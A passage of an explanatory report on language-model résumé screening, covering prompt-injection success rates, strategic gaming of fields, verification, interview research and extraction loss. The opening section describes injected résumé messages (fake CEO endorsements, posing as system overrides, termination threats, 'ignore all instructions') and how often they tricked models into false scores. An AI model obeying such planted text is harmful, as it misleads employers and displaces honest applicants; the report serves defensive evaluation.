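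| Model | Successful attacks out of 240 | Success rate, percent |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23 | 9.6 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 20.8 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 117 | 48.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 125 | 52.1 |

Overall, 317 of the 1,200 attacks (26 percent) succeeded. The output always followed the fixed format, but that didn't prevent these attacks, because a false 3 fits the format as well as an accurate one.

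The prompt's design mattered about as much as the model. Across the five models, the attacks succeeded 4 percent of the time with the best prompt and 54 percent with the worst. The best prompt put the résumé in a separate message, marked it as untrusted, and warned right before and after it that this candidate was trying to manipulate the evaluation. With that prompt, every attack failed on four of the models, and two of the ten attacks still worked on GPT-4.1 nano. The worst prompts contained no warning. Akdemir and Levy also tried adding a yes-or-no field for whether the résumé attempted manipulation. Without a warning, the field lowered the success rate from 54 to 34 percent when the résumé arrived as the result of a tool request, but the rate rose from 50 to 54 percent when the résumé was in the developer's own instructions.

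The success rate also depended heavily on the wording of the planted message. A message claiming that the chief executive had already chosen the candidate and needed the file to look meritocratic succeeded 47 percent of the time. Messages that posed as a system test or override, or threatened the model with termination, succeeded 37 to 39 percent of the time. A plain order to ignore all instructions, with a claim that the candidate exceeded every qualification, succeeded only 17 percent of the time, and appeals to sympathy or guilt succeeded 8 to 31 percent of the time. A filter for stock phrases about ignoring instructions would catch most of the real examples that Akdemir and Levy print, but it would miss some of the more successful messages, such as the threat of termination.

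These percentages are shares of experiments, not an applicant's chance of getting an interview. The test was also strict. By a rough calculation, a fall in the share of zeros from 34 to 29 percent would have been too small to count, but a gain of that size could still lift an applicant over a cut-off. Akdemir and Levy did not measure how their warnings affected the accuracy of the labels for honest applicants, which they list as an important next step. This matters because the warnings that Mu and colleagues tested made a model reject more honest candidates.

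All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are probably too high for the best models of late 2026. Given the gap between o4-mini and GPT-4.1 mini, employers have reason to test the model and prompt they use, especially if they chose a small model to save money.

### False data in a correct extract

Data injection is by far the more common kind of hidden text in the hireEZ résumés. It gets through all of these designs, even if the extractor never follows planted instructions, because none of them checks the résumé against an outside source. If Elena's résumé lists software she has never opened, an extractor that enters "Yes" has recorded the résumé correctly, and the format check accepts the entry because "Yes" is a permitted value.

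Extraction can even make a false claim look more credible. A careful reader of the résumé might wonder why none of the listed programs appears in six years of work, but the extract doesn't show the mismatch. Checking a quotation against the résumé would catch a value the extractor made up, but it confirms only that the words are in the résumé.

### How people game fields they know about

A fixed schema gives applicants a short list of things to fake. Computer scientists study this as strategic classification. In the version that Hardt and colleagues set out in *Strategic Classification* (2015), a player called Jury first publishes a rule *f* that accepts or rejects people on their features. A second player, Contestant, knows the rule and may change a person's true features *x* into Δ(*x*) at a cost *c*(*x*, Δ(*x*)). Contestant wants to make

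*f*(Δ(*x*)) − *c*(*x*, Δ(*x*))

as large as possible, while Jury wants its verdict on the altered features to match the correct verdict on the true ones.

Suppose an employer wants people with at least five years' experience and announces that requirement. An interview is worth 1 to an applicant, and each invented year subtracts 0.4 from that for effort and risk. Inventing two years is worthwhile because it subtracts only 0.8, but inventing three would subtract 1.2. Everyone with three or more real years therefore gets through. If the employer expects this and raises the requirement to seven, only people with at least five real years will get through, and those with five or six will have to lie. The rule now selects the people the employer wanted, except that by allowing for lying it turns away honest applicants with five years.

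Real cases have many features and more complicated costs. Hardt and colleagues proved that for costs in general, even coming close to the best rule is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it quickly in every case. For one natural family of costs, they found a method that gets as close to the best rule as the designer wants. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) starts from the difficulty of the general problem and studies rules that are only locally best. An employer also seldom knows what lying costs each applicant. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017), Dong and colleagues study a designer who lacks this information and has to improve the rule each round by watching how people respond. One of their examples is a taxpayer who words a return to avoid an audit.

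The best field evidence comes from Kenya, where Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded their phone use. Lenders there use similar data to decide who gets a small loan. The researchers could not legally lend money, so they paid people according to the app's predictions about them. One weekly message offered up to 1,000 shillings, about ten dollars, if the app classified the person as a high earner.

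They first measured how easily people could change each habit, by paying them for one at a time. In their model, the cost of changing a habit rises with the square of the change. If a rule pays β for each unit of a habit and *c* is the cost parameter, a person will shift that habit by

β / *c*.

The estimates imply that paying one US cent per action would lead to about 29 extra texts a week but only two extra outgoing calls. In the raw data, payment affected texting 49 times as strongly as it affected the number of people called during working hours, though both estimates behind that ratio are imprecise. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change a habit as someone at the 10th.

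The researchers then compared standard rules, designed as if people would go on behaving as before, with rules that allowed for the expected gaming, mostly by giving less weight to habits that were easy to change. Some participants knew only what the app was meant to guess. Others saw the whole formula in plain language, such as so many shillings off for every ten texts and so many added for every ten calls, with a calculator for trying out different numbers, according to the study's 2026 online appendix.

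| Typical error in payments, US dollars | Formula secret | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | 3.78 | 4.64 |
| Rule that expects gaming | 3.71 | 4.13 |

Disclosing the formula increased the standard rule's error by 23 percent. Disclosing it and switching to the other rule at the same time increased error by 9.3 percent. When the formula was secret, people changed their habits, but only 38.5 percent of the estimated changes were in the direction that benefited them, compared with 75.4 percent once they had seen the formula.

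Björkegren and colleagues mention choosing interviewees from the text of their résumés as another possible use of their method, but their experiment was about phones. Distortion is probably a bigger problem for employers, because the participants had to actually send the text messages, while Elena can claim a skill by typing its name. In the model, *c* is close to zero for an unchecked claim, so even a small reward produces a large distortion.

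Keeping the schema secret would help only for a while, because applicants can learn most of the fields from the job advertisement and work out the rest by trial and error. Björkegren and colleagues cite a press report of a fraudster who studied a lender's decisions for months using 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. A model that reads whole documents has no published list of fields, which may make it harder to game precisely, but applicants can still raise their ratings by pasting in the job advertisement.

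An employer could also drop every field that is easy to fake. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this and found that it threw out useful information and sometimes made predictions worse. Choosing fields that people can improve mainly by becoming more qualified looks more promising. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of an exam that leads students to study. If the forecasting field records the result of a supervised test, the obvious way for Elena to raise her score is to learn forecasting.

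### Checking fields against outside records

A structured extract is much easier to verify than an essay. A program can check "bachelor's degree, 2016" against a university's records, but it can't do much to verify a paragraph about leadership. If the university's record replaces the résumé's value, neither a hidden instruction nor a false claim in the résumé can affect that field. Verification is the only remedy discussed here that works against both.

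Outside confirmation works only for fields that have a record. Of the ten fields in Elena's original extract, four concern her degree or her right to work, and a university or public authority could confirm them. A former employer might confirm three more: her years of work, her job type and the date she left. The hospital group would need a reference or a test for the other three, which are the number of people she supervised and her skills in Python and demand forecasting. Evidence scores like Indeed's, which run from 0 to 4, are judgements, so no outside body can confirm that they are correct.

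Checking claims costs less than it might seem, because the employer doesn't have to check everyone. It can rank all the applicants on their claims, check from the top down, and remove anyone whose claims are false until it has enough people to interview. If 30 percent of the high-ranked applicants have lied, filling ten interview places takes about 14 sets of checks (10 / 0.7), however many people applied. Honest applicants move back up as the liars ranked above them are removed. If the employer checks only the person about to get an offer, the honest applicants whom liars pushed down have already missed their interviews.

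People also distort facts that officials could in principle check when public benefits may depend on them. Björkegren and colleagues' 2020 version cites a study by Banerjee and colleagues in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16 percent in a later survey, apparently to look poorer. In Colombia, Camacho and Conover found that after local officials learned the formula for deciding who qualified for social programmes, manipulation reached the equivalent of 7 percent of the national health and social security budget. They also heard stories of families hiding assets, and of people borrowing and lending children, whom a home visit would have wrongly confirmed as members of the household.

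In the Colombian case, the people who knew the formula were officials, so a check is only as reliable as the people who carry it out. The same 2020 paper cites Niehaus and colleagues, who found that where officials may be corrupt, using more indicators of poverty can send benefits to the wrong people more often, because eligibility becomes harder to verify. This favors a few well-checked fields over many unchecked ones, although evidence about corrupt officials may not apply to a company's recruiters.

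Verification is also harder on some honest people than on others. A database might confirm a local graduate's degree in seconds. Elena's foreign university may answer slowly or not at all, and her five-year diploma has no exact local equivalent. If the system treats "not confirmed" as "No", she gets no credit for a degree she has. The schema therefore needs a separate value for claims that couldn't yet be checked, and someone has to follow those up before the interview places are filled.

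## What research on structured interviews shows about human raters

A university can confirm Elena Marin's degree, but a rater has to judge from her words whether she deserves a 2 or a 4 for demand forecasting, and that score is only as good as the rater's method. Psychologists have studied such methods for decades in job interviews, where human raters can either form a general impression or fill in a set of scores.

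In an unstructured interview, each interviewer asks whatever seems useful and forms an impression. In 1979, a new law required the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to take 50 extra students, so it admitted applicants it had already rejected, largely on impressions from such interviews. *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) reports that by the end of medical school and one further year of training, these students did not differ meaningfully from their classmates in drop-out rates, academic or clinical performance, or honours.

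### What "structure" means

*A Review of Structure in the Selection Interview* (Campion, Palmer and Campion, 1997) lists 15 components of a structured interview. Three matter most for designing a rating system, and an employer can adopt any one of these without the other two.

One way to structure an interview is to ask every candidate the same questions. If the hospital group asks each candidate to describe a delivery plan that went wrong, differences between the answers come from the candidates and not from the interviewer's choice of topic.

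Another is to score each answer separately on an anchored scale, which describes in words what each score means. For forecasting, a candidate might get a 0 for giving no example, a 2 for describing a forecast she made, and a 4 for also explaining how far off it was and what she changed.

The last is mechanical combination. The interviewer may have strong feelings about Elena by the end, but the total comes from a fixed rule.

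The résumé-screening system that Lo and colleagues describe produces separate scores and combines them in a fixed weighted sum, but it doesn't ask applicants common questions. Each applicant decides what to put in a résumé. If a résumé doesn't mention forecasting, the applicant may never have done any or may not have thought it worth including, and extraction can't show which. A structured interviewer would have asked. An employer that wants every applicant to answer the same questions has to ask them when it collects the evidence, for example in writing.

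### How well interviews predict performance

For two decades the standard figures for the validity of selection methods came from *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998), which summarised 85 years of research. In 2022 Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that many of those figures were too high. The table gives both sets of figures for some common methods, as listed in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Validity varies between workplaces, so the last column gives the level it should exceed in about nine out of ten.

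| Method | Schmidt and Hunter | 2022 revision | Exceeded in nine settings out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | .18 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | .23 |
| Work sample test | .54 | .33 | .21 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | −.01 |
| Years of job experience | .18 | .07 | −.07 |

The revision concerns range restriction. An employer can measure job performance only among the people it hired. If it hired them for their interview scores, low scorers are missing from the data, and the correlation between score and performance looks weaker than it would among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust it upwards. When an employer hires the top half of applicants on one score alone, the spread of that score among those hired is 60 percent of its spread among all applicants, and the usual correction raises the correlation by about two thirds, for example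 from .24 to .40.

About 80 percent of the studies, however, test a method on current employees, whom the employer had chosen in some other way. Sackett and colleagues calculate that the spread then shrinks very little, so the proper correction is generally under 10 percent, which would raise .24 to no more than about .26. Earlier summaries took the large correction from the minority of studies that could supply one and applied it to all of them.

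Other specialists dispute the new figures. *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) argues against the advice not to correct studies of current employees. *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"* (Bobko, Roth and colleagues, 2025) calls the new ranking misleading because it compares corrected figures for some methods with uncorrected figures for others. An employer choosing between an interview and a knowledge test should treat the order in the table as provisional.

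Structured interviews still did better than unstructured ones in both sets of figures, though, by .13 in the old and .23 in the new. This advantage is an average, and in a setting near the bottom of the range for structured interviews, at .18, a structured interview does no better than a typical unstructured one. The figures also compare whole interview formats, so we can't tell from them how much of the gain comes from common questions and how much from the scoring.

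Years of experience, in the bottom row, predicts job performance barely better than chance. This matters for anyone who writes a schema, because it is the usual example of a good closed field, one that is easy to extract and confirm. Elena's "6" could be accurate and still give the hospital group almost no information about how she would do the job.

### The same evidence, combined by a rule or by an expert

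The clearest evidence for one part of structure concerns the final step, combining information about a person into a prediction. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies in which a formula and human experts predicted the same outcome from the same kinds of evidence, such as test scores, interviews and exercises.

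| Outcome predicted | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Promotion | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in job training | .31 | .16 |
| Student grades | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic results | .47 | .46 |

The formula's validity for predicting job performance was more than 50 percent higher than the experts', even though the experts knew the jobs and organisations and often had more information about the applicants than the formula used. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that an employer that hires three in ten applicants can lose a quarter of the benefit of its selection system by letting experts combine the evidence.

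There were only seventeen studies, and several were small. Under the strictest statistical assumptions, the formula's advantage over the experts disappeared for two of the outcomes, although the experts didn't outperform it. In one study of 38 students, faculty ratings did better than the formula, at .74 against .54.

Experts lose accuracy partly because they apply their own standards inconsistently. Suppose an interviewer usually counts forecasting twice as heavily as Python. Elena scores 3 for forecasting and 1 for Python, so she gets 7, while a rival who scores 2 on both gets 6. But the rival tells a good story about a Python script, the interviewer weights the two skills equally this time, and the candidates tie. Researchers can work out an expert's usual weights from past ratings and put them into a formula. Kuncel and colleagues note that such a formula regularly predicts better than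 the expert whose ratings it is based on. Studies that test whether experts' departures from their usual weights reflect insight typically find that they add little or no accuracy beyond the formula.

The weights don't have to be perfect, because a weighted sum keeps most of its accuracy when they change moderately. An employer with too few past hires to estimate weights can take them from published research or ask several experts to set them in advance.

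These findings don't limit what the rater may read. *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* stresses that mechanical and holistic judgment differ in how people combine information, not in which valid information they use, and that a formula can include an interviewer's subjective scores. For an AI system, restricting the input to closed fields and combining information mechanically are therefore separate choices. A model that receives ten clean fields and then gives an overall verdict is still making a holistic judgment. The closed fields protect it against injected instructions, but it doesn't use a fixed rule to combine them, and the fixed rule has the better evidence for accuracy.

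### Interviews that made predictions worse

Dana and colleagues tested whether an unstructured interview that predicts only weakly is at least harmless. In their study, 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University each interviewed a fellow student for 20 minutes and then predicted that student's grade average for one semester. Before predicting, the interviewers learned the student's previous average and were told that it was the best statistical predictor of grades at the university. Most then made a second prediction, about a student they hadn't met, from background information and previous grades alone.

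Predictions made after an interview correlated .31 with actual grades, compared with .61 for predictions made without one. Using the previous grade average alone as the prediction would have given a correlation of .65.

Some of the interviews were partly nonsense. In two of the three groups, interviewers could ask only questions with two possible answers, such as yes or no. In one of these groups, the student being interviewed stopped answering truthfully after a break halfway through. She looked instead at the first letters of the last two words of each question. If both fell in the same half of the alphabet she said yes, and otherwise no. If a proportion *p* of such words begin with a letter from the first half, the chance of a yes is

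*p*² + (1 − *p*)²,

which stays close to one half even when *p* doesn't. With *p* at 0.7, for instance, it is 0.58. The answers therefore sounded reasonably balanced, although they had nothing to do with her.

| | Any question, true answers | Two-choice questions, true answers | Two-choice questions, half answered at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of predictions with grades | .29 | .20 | .42 |
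| "I am able to infer a lot about this person" (1 to 4) | 2.80 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| The interview gave valuable information (1 to 4) | 3.12 | 3.00 | 3.31 |

The differences between the groups could be due to chance. But the interviewers who got random answers felt they had learned just as much as the others. Dana and colleagues call this sensemaking. They describe a job candidate who walked calmly into an interview 25 minutes late because someone had given her the wrong time. The panel offered her the job, and one member later praised her composure. Nobody had asked whether she knew she was late, and the panel could have read the same calm as arrogance.

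There is weaker evidence that interviews harm accuracy than that they make raters overconfident. The study had only seven semester averages to predict, from five students. Participants also made the prediction without an interview last, so practice may have improved it. In a follow-up, 64 students watched recorded interviews and predicted no worse with them (.28) than without them (.26), though previous grades were also less predictive for the students in those recordings than for those in the first study. The interviews still gave viewers an illusion of insight. Viewers were told that half the recordings contained random answers, but they judged 19 of the 32 random ones to be genuine. When 169 other students ranked the methods by how much they would help, 57 percent ranked an interview with random answers above no interview.

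*Overconfidence in personnel selection* (Kausel Vecchiola, 2016) reports similar harm among people who hire for a living. According to Scientific American's *Interviews May Lead Us Astray When Hiring Someone*, managers compared pairs of profiles based on real airline employees and picked the person they expected to perform better. All of them saw intelligence and conscientiousness test scores, and some also saw scores from an unstructured interview. The managers who saw the interview scores made worse choices. In a further experiment, undergraduates bet points on their own forecasts, and those who saw the interview scores were more overconfident and lost more of their bets.

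The managers in that experiment never met the candidates or read what they had said. They saw each interview only as a number, as they would in a closed field, and it still made their judgments worse. Putting weak evidence in a structured field doesn't make it stronger, and a rater who combines fields by judgment may give it too much weight.

### How irrelevant details weaken good evidence

One likely cause is the dilution effect, which Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley described in 1981 using material taken partly from interviews. People who have a useful piece of evidence rely on it less once they also receive details that don't help the prediction. If an interviewer knows that Elena built her employer's weekly forecast, and then hears about her choir, her street and her taste in films, her work on the forecast should count for as much as before. In a typical dilution experiment, the useful evidence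 counts for less, and predictions move closer to the average.

Scoring each answer as it comes might prevent dilution. LaBella and Koehler (2004) had people revise an estimate after each draw of a coloured ball from an urn. Dilution didn't appear, because people mostly ignored the uninformative draws. *Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026) describes that result, but also cites an older urn study in which uninformative draws did pull step-by-step estimates towards even odds. The same happened in its own experiment.

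Participants tried to work out which of two suspects had committed a series of thefts, and stated a probability after each clue. Some clues named a suspect, while others described the investigation without mentioning either man. Clues of the second kind were equally likely whichever man was guilty, so they should not have changed the stated probability. A second group read the same story, but in place of each useless clue they got a message that there was no new information. A third group solved the same problem with urns.

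| After a useless signal | Story with useless clues | Urns | Story with "no information" messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of estimates that changed, percent | 76.3 | 63.6 | 61.7 |
| Average size of change, in probability | .142 | .103 | .051 |
| Participants who typically reset to even odds, percent | 36.7 | 21.6 | 8.9 |

Many people went back to exactly 50 percent right after a useless clue, even when earlier clues had pointed strongly to one suspect. They almost never did this when they got the plain message instead of the useless clue.

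This study comes closest, of the work on human raters discussed here, to supporting a filter between the document and the rater. People who received "no information" instead of an irrelevant detail retained what they had already learned, and the surrounding story did them no harm. But the researchers could filter safely because they had designed the clues and knew which were useless. The hospital group has only its own opinion about whether two years spent nursing a parent are relevant to a logistics job.

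### Delaying the overall impression

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalls being asked, as a young Israeli army officer in the mid-1950s, to improve the interview used to assign recruits to combat roles. Interviewers had been chatting with each recruit for 15 or 20 minutes and forming a general impression, which predicted almost nothing.

Kahneman chose six traits, including responsibility and sociability, and for each wrote factual questions about the recruit's life before the army, such as how many jobs he had held and how often he took part in sports. Interviewers had to finish one trait and score it from 1 to 5 before starting the next, so that a good impression on one trait would not influence the other scores. They were told to leave predictions about the recruit's future to a formula. The interviewers objected, and one complained that Kahneman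 was turning them into robots. As a concession, he had them close their eyes after the last score, imagine the recruit as a soldier and give an overall rating from 1 to 5.

The sum of the six scores predicted later performance much better than the old interviews had, though far from perfectly. To Kahneman's surprise, the closed-eyes rating did just as well as the sum. The same interviewers' general impressions had been useless before, but now the interviewers formed an impression after collecting facts and scoring each trait.

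Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony (2019) turned this into a procedure for business decisions in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*. The people in charge list the key assessments in advance and have each one made on the facts, independently of the others. They discuss the decision as a whole only after all the assessments are complete, and may then use their intuition.

The army result seems to conflict with the pooled studies, in which experts did worse than a formula even when they had good scores in front of them. It comes from one organisation, as its designer remembered it more than fifty years later, so the pooled studies should carry more weight. But neither supports forming an overall verdict first and then filling in the separate scores to match.

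### The broken leg

The best-known argument for letting people overrule a formula comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book began the modern debate about formulas and experts. In his example, a formula gives a 90 percent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would overrule the formula, which has no variable for broken legs because they are so rare.

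Résumés can also contain rare but important facts, like the broken leg. Suppose Elena mentions in passing that she helped design the delivery software that the hospital group bought last month. None of the ten fields would record this, though it might matter more than all of them together. A structured interview could also miss it if no question brought it up.

Meehl replied that if experts were good at spotting such facts, they would beat formulas overall, and they don't. Dana and colleagues point out that this treats every error as equally serious. An employer might accept slightly worse choices among ordinary candidates to avoid one disastrous hire. But Dana and colleagues doubt that unstructured interviews achieve even this, since people who can make sense of random answers will probably see many such facts where there are none.

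In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service jobs and had begun to use an online test, which marked each applicant green, yellow or red. New hires stayed in the job about 15 percent longer once a firm had the test. Managers could still overrule it by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one was available, but those who made more of these exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner. If the managers had made exceptions because they had useful information the test missed, their hires should have stayed at least as long as other managers' hires.

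These jobs had high turnover, and staying longer is only part of doing well. The finding also covers exceptions as a group, so there may be a few good ones among many bad ones. Still, it suggests that an unconditional right to overrule does more harm than good. Meehl's professor is an easy case because the fact is specific, anyone can check it, and its bearing on the prediction is obvious. A manager's sense that Elena would fit in has none of those qualities. An employer could allow exceptions only for facts like the one about the professor, require them in writing, and later compare how those hires turned out.

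### One evaluator per applicant or one per criterion

Employers with many applicants also have to divide the work among evaluators. They can give each evaluator a few complete applications or a single criterion to score across many applicants, as teachers do when each marks one exam question. Wang, Baharav and colleagues (2022) compared the two schemes in *Allocation Schemes in Analytic Evaluation*, using theory, simulations and experiments with online workers. A fixed rule combined the scores in both schemes.

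Dividing the work by criterion made evaluators' scores more accurate about where each applicant stood in the whole pool. Someone who has read 200 answers about forecasting knows what a good one looks like. Dividing the work by applicant was more efficient, partly because an evaluator could skim the rest of an application once the candidate had clearly failed one criterion.

An example shows why the results on bias were mixed. Suppose one evaluator in five is biased against people with foreign degrees, and the employer scores five criteria. If a single evaluator scores each applicant, 20 percent of foreign graduates get a biased evaluator on every criterion and the other 80 percent get none. If five randomly chosen evaluators each score one criterion, the chance that all five are biased is 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000, but the chance that at least one is biased is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. Dividing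 the work by criterion therefore exposes more applicants to bias but usually affects less of each one's score, and whether that helps depends on how close those applicants are to the cut-off.

Both halves of this comparison change when the rater is a language model. If the employer has one model score all five criteria in separate requests, any bias in the model is present in all five, so splitting the work doesn't reduce it. Scoring 200 answers one at a time doesn't make the model better calibrated either, because it normally starts each request with no memory of the last. It would need examples of weak and strong answers in the prompt. Separate requests can still stop the score on one criterion from influencing the next.

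### Which human faults a language model shares

These findings apply to AI raters only to the extent that models make similar errors. Irrelevant text can affect models' judgments. Baxi and colleagues found that one sentence of empty praise moved résumés up DeepSeek-V3.2's ranking. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Freda Shi, Xinyun Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems, and the models of the time solved far fewer of them.

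Order affects models as it affects people. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Lianmin Zheng, Wei-Lin Chiang and colleagues asked models which of two answers was better, then swapped the order of the answers and asked again. GPT-4 gave the same verdict only about two thirds of the time, and weaker models did so less often. Today's models are far more capable, and an employer can easily repeat the test by reversing the order of two résumés.

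The way models generate text is also a reason to expect something like the old army interviewers' mistake. A model writes its answer token by token, so if a prompt asks for an overall verdict before separate scores, the verdict can influence the scores. A prompt can just as easily ask for the scores first.

Unlike interviewers, models don't get tired or hungry. An employer can also have a model score the same answer ten times and take the average, which would remove some of the inconsistency that makes human experts less accurate than their own formulas. None of these experiments shows whether a model combining scores by judgment would still do worse than a fixed sum. Since the sum costs less and is easier to inspect, the model's judgment should replace it only if tests show that it is more accurate.

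### Hearing the answer before scoring it

A structured interviewer hears everything the candidate says before scoring it. For example, the interviewer lets Elena finish describing how she rerouted refrigerated vans during a strike, then decides whether the answer earns a 3 or a 4. The research therefore fits a model that reads a full answer, scores it against a written scale and passes the score to a fixed rule. In a closed-field system, that model is the extractor. The research gives much less support to adding another model that sees only the fields and judges them for itself, because that model resembles the experts whom the formula outperformed.

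Some evidence favours withholding information from raters. Campion and colleagues consider control over what else the interviewer sees, such as test scores and application forms, to be part of structure. *Best practices for interviewing applicants for medical school admissions* describes a study in which hiding grades and admission-test scores from unstructured interviewers made their ratings less biased, with almost no change in reliability, which was poor either way. The purpose was to get an independent score for the interview, and the grades could still count in the final decision.

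The students who predicted grades and the managers who chose between airline employees also did better without the interview, but they already had a strong predictor, and the interview distracted them from it. Elena's extract contains nothing comparable to a previous grade average. It lists her years of experience, which predict very little, and two untested skills. If the hospital group had a good work-sample score for her, her prose might distract from it, but without one, the prose may be the best evidence the group has.

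## How much useful information is lost in extraction

The hospital group has no work-sample score for Elena Marin, so it has to decide how much of her prose it can afford to lose. Information theory sets a limit on what an extract can hold. Let *Y* be the outcome the employer wants to predict, such as how well Elena does the job after a year. Let *X* be her full résumé, *E* the extraction procedure and *E*(*X*) the completed fields. The mutual information *I*(*Y*;*X*) measures, in bits, how much knowing *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y* on average. Then

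*I*(*Y*;*X*) ≥ *I*(*Y*;*E*(*X*)).

Fields extracted from a résumé can't hold more information about a candidate's performance than the résumé itself, because anyone with the résumé could fill in the fields and make the same prediction. They hold just as much only when the material left out would add nothing to the prediction.

This holds only if the fields come from the résumé alone. Once the hospital group confirms Elena's degree with her university, the degree field contains information the résumé didn't, and the extract may become more informative than the résumé. An extractor's general knowledge, such as that delivery planners often know Python, doesn't give the extract this advantage, because a reader of the full résumé could apply the same knowledge.

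How much useful information is lost depends on which facts the schema keeps, and a small extract can keep enough. If the group only wants to know whether Elena will succeed or fail, and half of its hires succeed, there is one bit of uncertainty to remove. Ten fields with five possible values each can hold about 23 bits. Even one number would be enough if it were the best possible estimate of her chance of success.

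### Why a fallible rater may do better with less

The inequality concerns what an ideal rater could learn. A real one may also give weight to the choir.

Suppose a rater could use three pieces of evidence, or cues. All are standardised, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each is independent of the others. Cue *A* is in the extract and has a correlation of 0.5 with job performance. Cue *B* is useful context that appears only in the full text, with a correlation of 0.3. Cue *C* also appears only in the full text and has no connection with performance. A rater who sees just the extract has a validity of 0.5. A rater who reads everything, and weights the useful cues by their validities, gives the score

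*S* = 0.5*A* + 0.3*B* + *vC*,

where *v* is the weight on the irrelevant cue. The covariance of *S* with performance is 0.5² + 0.3² = 0.34, to which *C* adds nothing. But *C* does spread the scores out, so their standard deviation is √(0.34 + *v*²). Dividing one by the other gives

validity = 0.34 / √(0.34 + *v*²).

| Weight on the irrelevant cue (*v*) | Validity of full reading | Validity of the extract |
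|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

Full reading is better only while *v*, the weight on an irrelevant detail, stays below about 0.35. That is more than the weight on the useful context, so a single irrelevant detail has to distract the rater quite badly before the extract is better. But ten independent irrelevant details with a weight of only 0.11 each do as much harm as one with a weight of 0.35. Random inconsistency adds to the harm because it also spreads the scores without tracking performance.

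If the extract has validity *a* and the extra context has validity *b*, the break-even weight is

*v* = (*b* / *a*) √(*a*² + *b*²).

With a weak extract, say *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.3, the formula gives 0.95, so the rater could weight the irrelevant cue three times as heavily as the useful context and still do no worse than with the fields alone. Withholding the text therefore helps mainly when the fields already predict well, as previous grades did for the students in Dana and colleagues' study. Elena's fields, with years of experience at the top, are probably closer to the weak case. The formula also assumes that the rater weights the useful cues correctly. A rater who gets those wrong too can put less weight on the irrelevant cue before doing worse than with the fields alone.

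Nobody has measured *v* for a language model that screens résumés, but some models clearly respond to things that should carry no weight. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and presented the same facts about each in five ways: bullet points, paragraphs, padded prose, AI-polished prose and a layout garbled as if by faulty text extraction. Six small open models scored every résumé separately, and the researchers compared the scores in pairs. Changing the presentation reversed between 28.5 and 45.6 percent of the decisions about which candidate was better. The most accurate model put the stronger candidate ahead in 78.1 percent of pairs, yet 29.6 percent of its decisions changed.

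About a fifth of the pairs were equally qualified candidates, for whom a tiny shift in score can create or break a tie, so the figures overstate how often a clearly better candidate lost out. The models are also far weaker than the best ones of late 2026. A simple program that counted matching skills, tasks and years of experience made no mistakes and never changed a decision. However, Chen and Xiao had built the candidates from those same phrases, and they treat the program's perfect score only as a check that the benchmark works.

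### Facts that have no field

Elena spent part of a strike rerouting refrigerated vans full of medicines. For a hospital group, this may be the most interesting thing in her résumé, but none of the ten fields can record it. The employer wrote the schema before it knew about her, so the fields cover what applicants usually have in common and are most likely to miss unusual facts like Meehl's broken leg.

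Adding more fields helps only up to a point. A field for crisis logistics would be empty for nearly everyone, and the next applicant's unusual fact would need a different field. A free-text field for "anything else relevant" would capture the detail about the vans, but it would also let planted instructions reach the rater.

Extraction can also lose information within a field that exists, as it does with the reason for Elena's two-year gap. An employer that records how its hires turn out can estimate the combined size of these losses by predicting performance from the fields, then testing whether a score based on the full résumés predicts any of the remaining error. If it doesn't, the raters were getting nothing useful from the missing text, even if the text contained useful information.

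### Wrong values

Extractors make most of their mistakes in the parts of a document that contain the most evidence. *Layout-Aware Parsing Meets Efficient LLMs* (2025) reports the accuracy of several résumé extractors on synthetic résumés, by type of field.

| Extractor | Dates | Names of employers, schools and the like | Long passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bello, an older tool without a language model | .852 | .841 | .469 |
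| Claude 4 reading the scanned text | .977 | .939 | .731 |
| Claude 4 with a program that works out the page layout | .960 | .963 | .825 |

Part of the gap may come from how the answers were marked, since a long passage can differ from the reference answer in more ways than a date can. Still, an extractor uses dates to calculate years of experience, which hardly predict performance, while the evidence that Elena can forecast is in a long passage.

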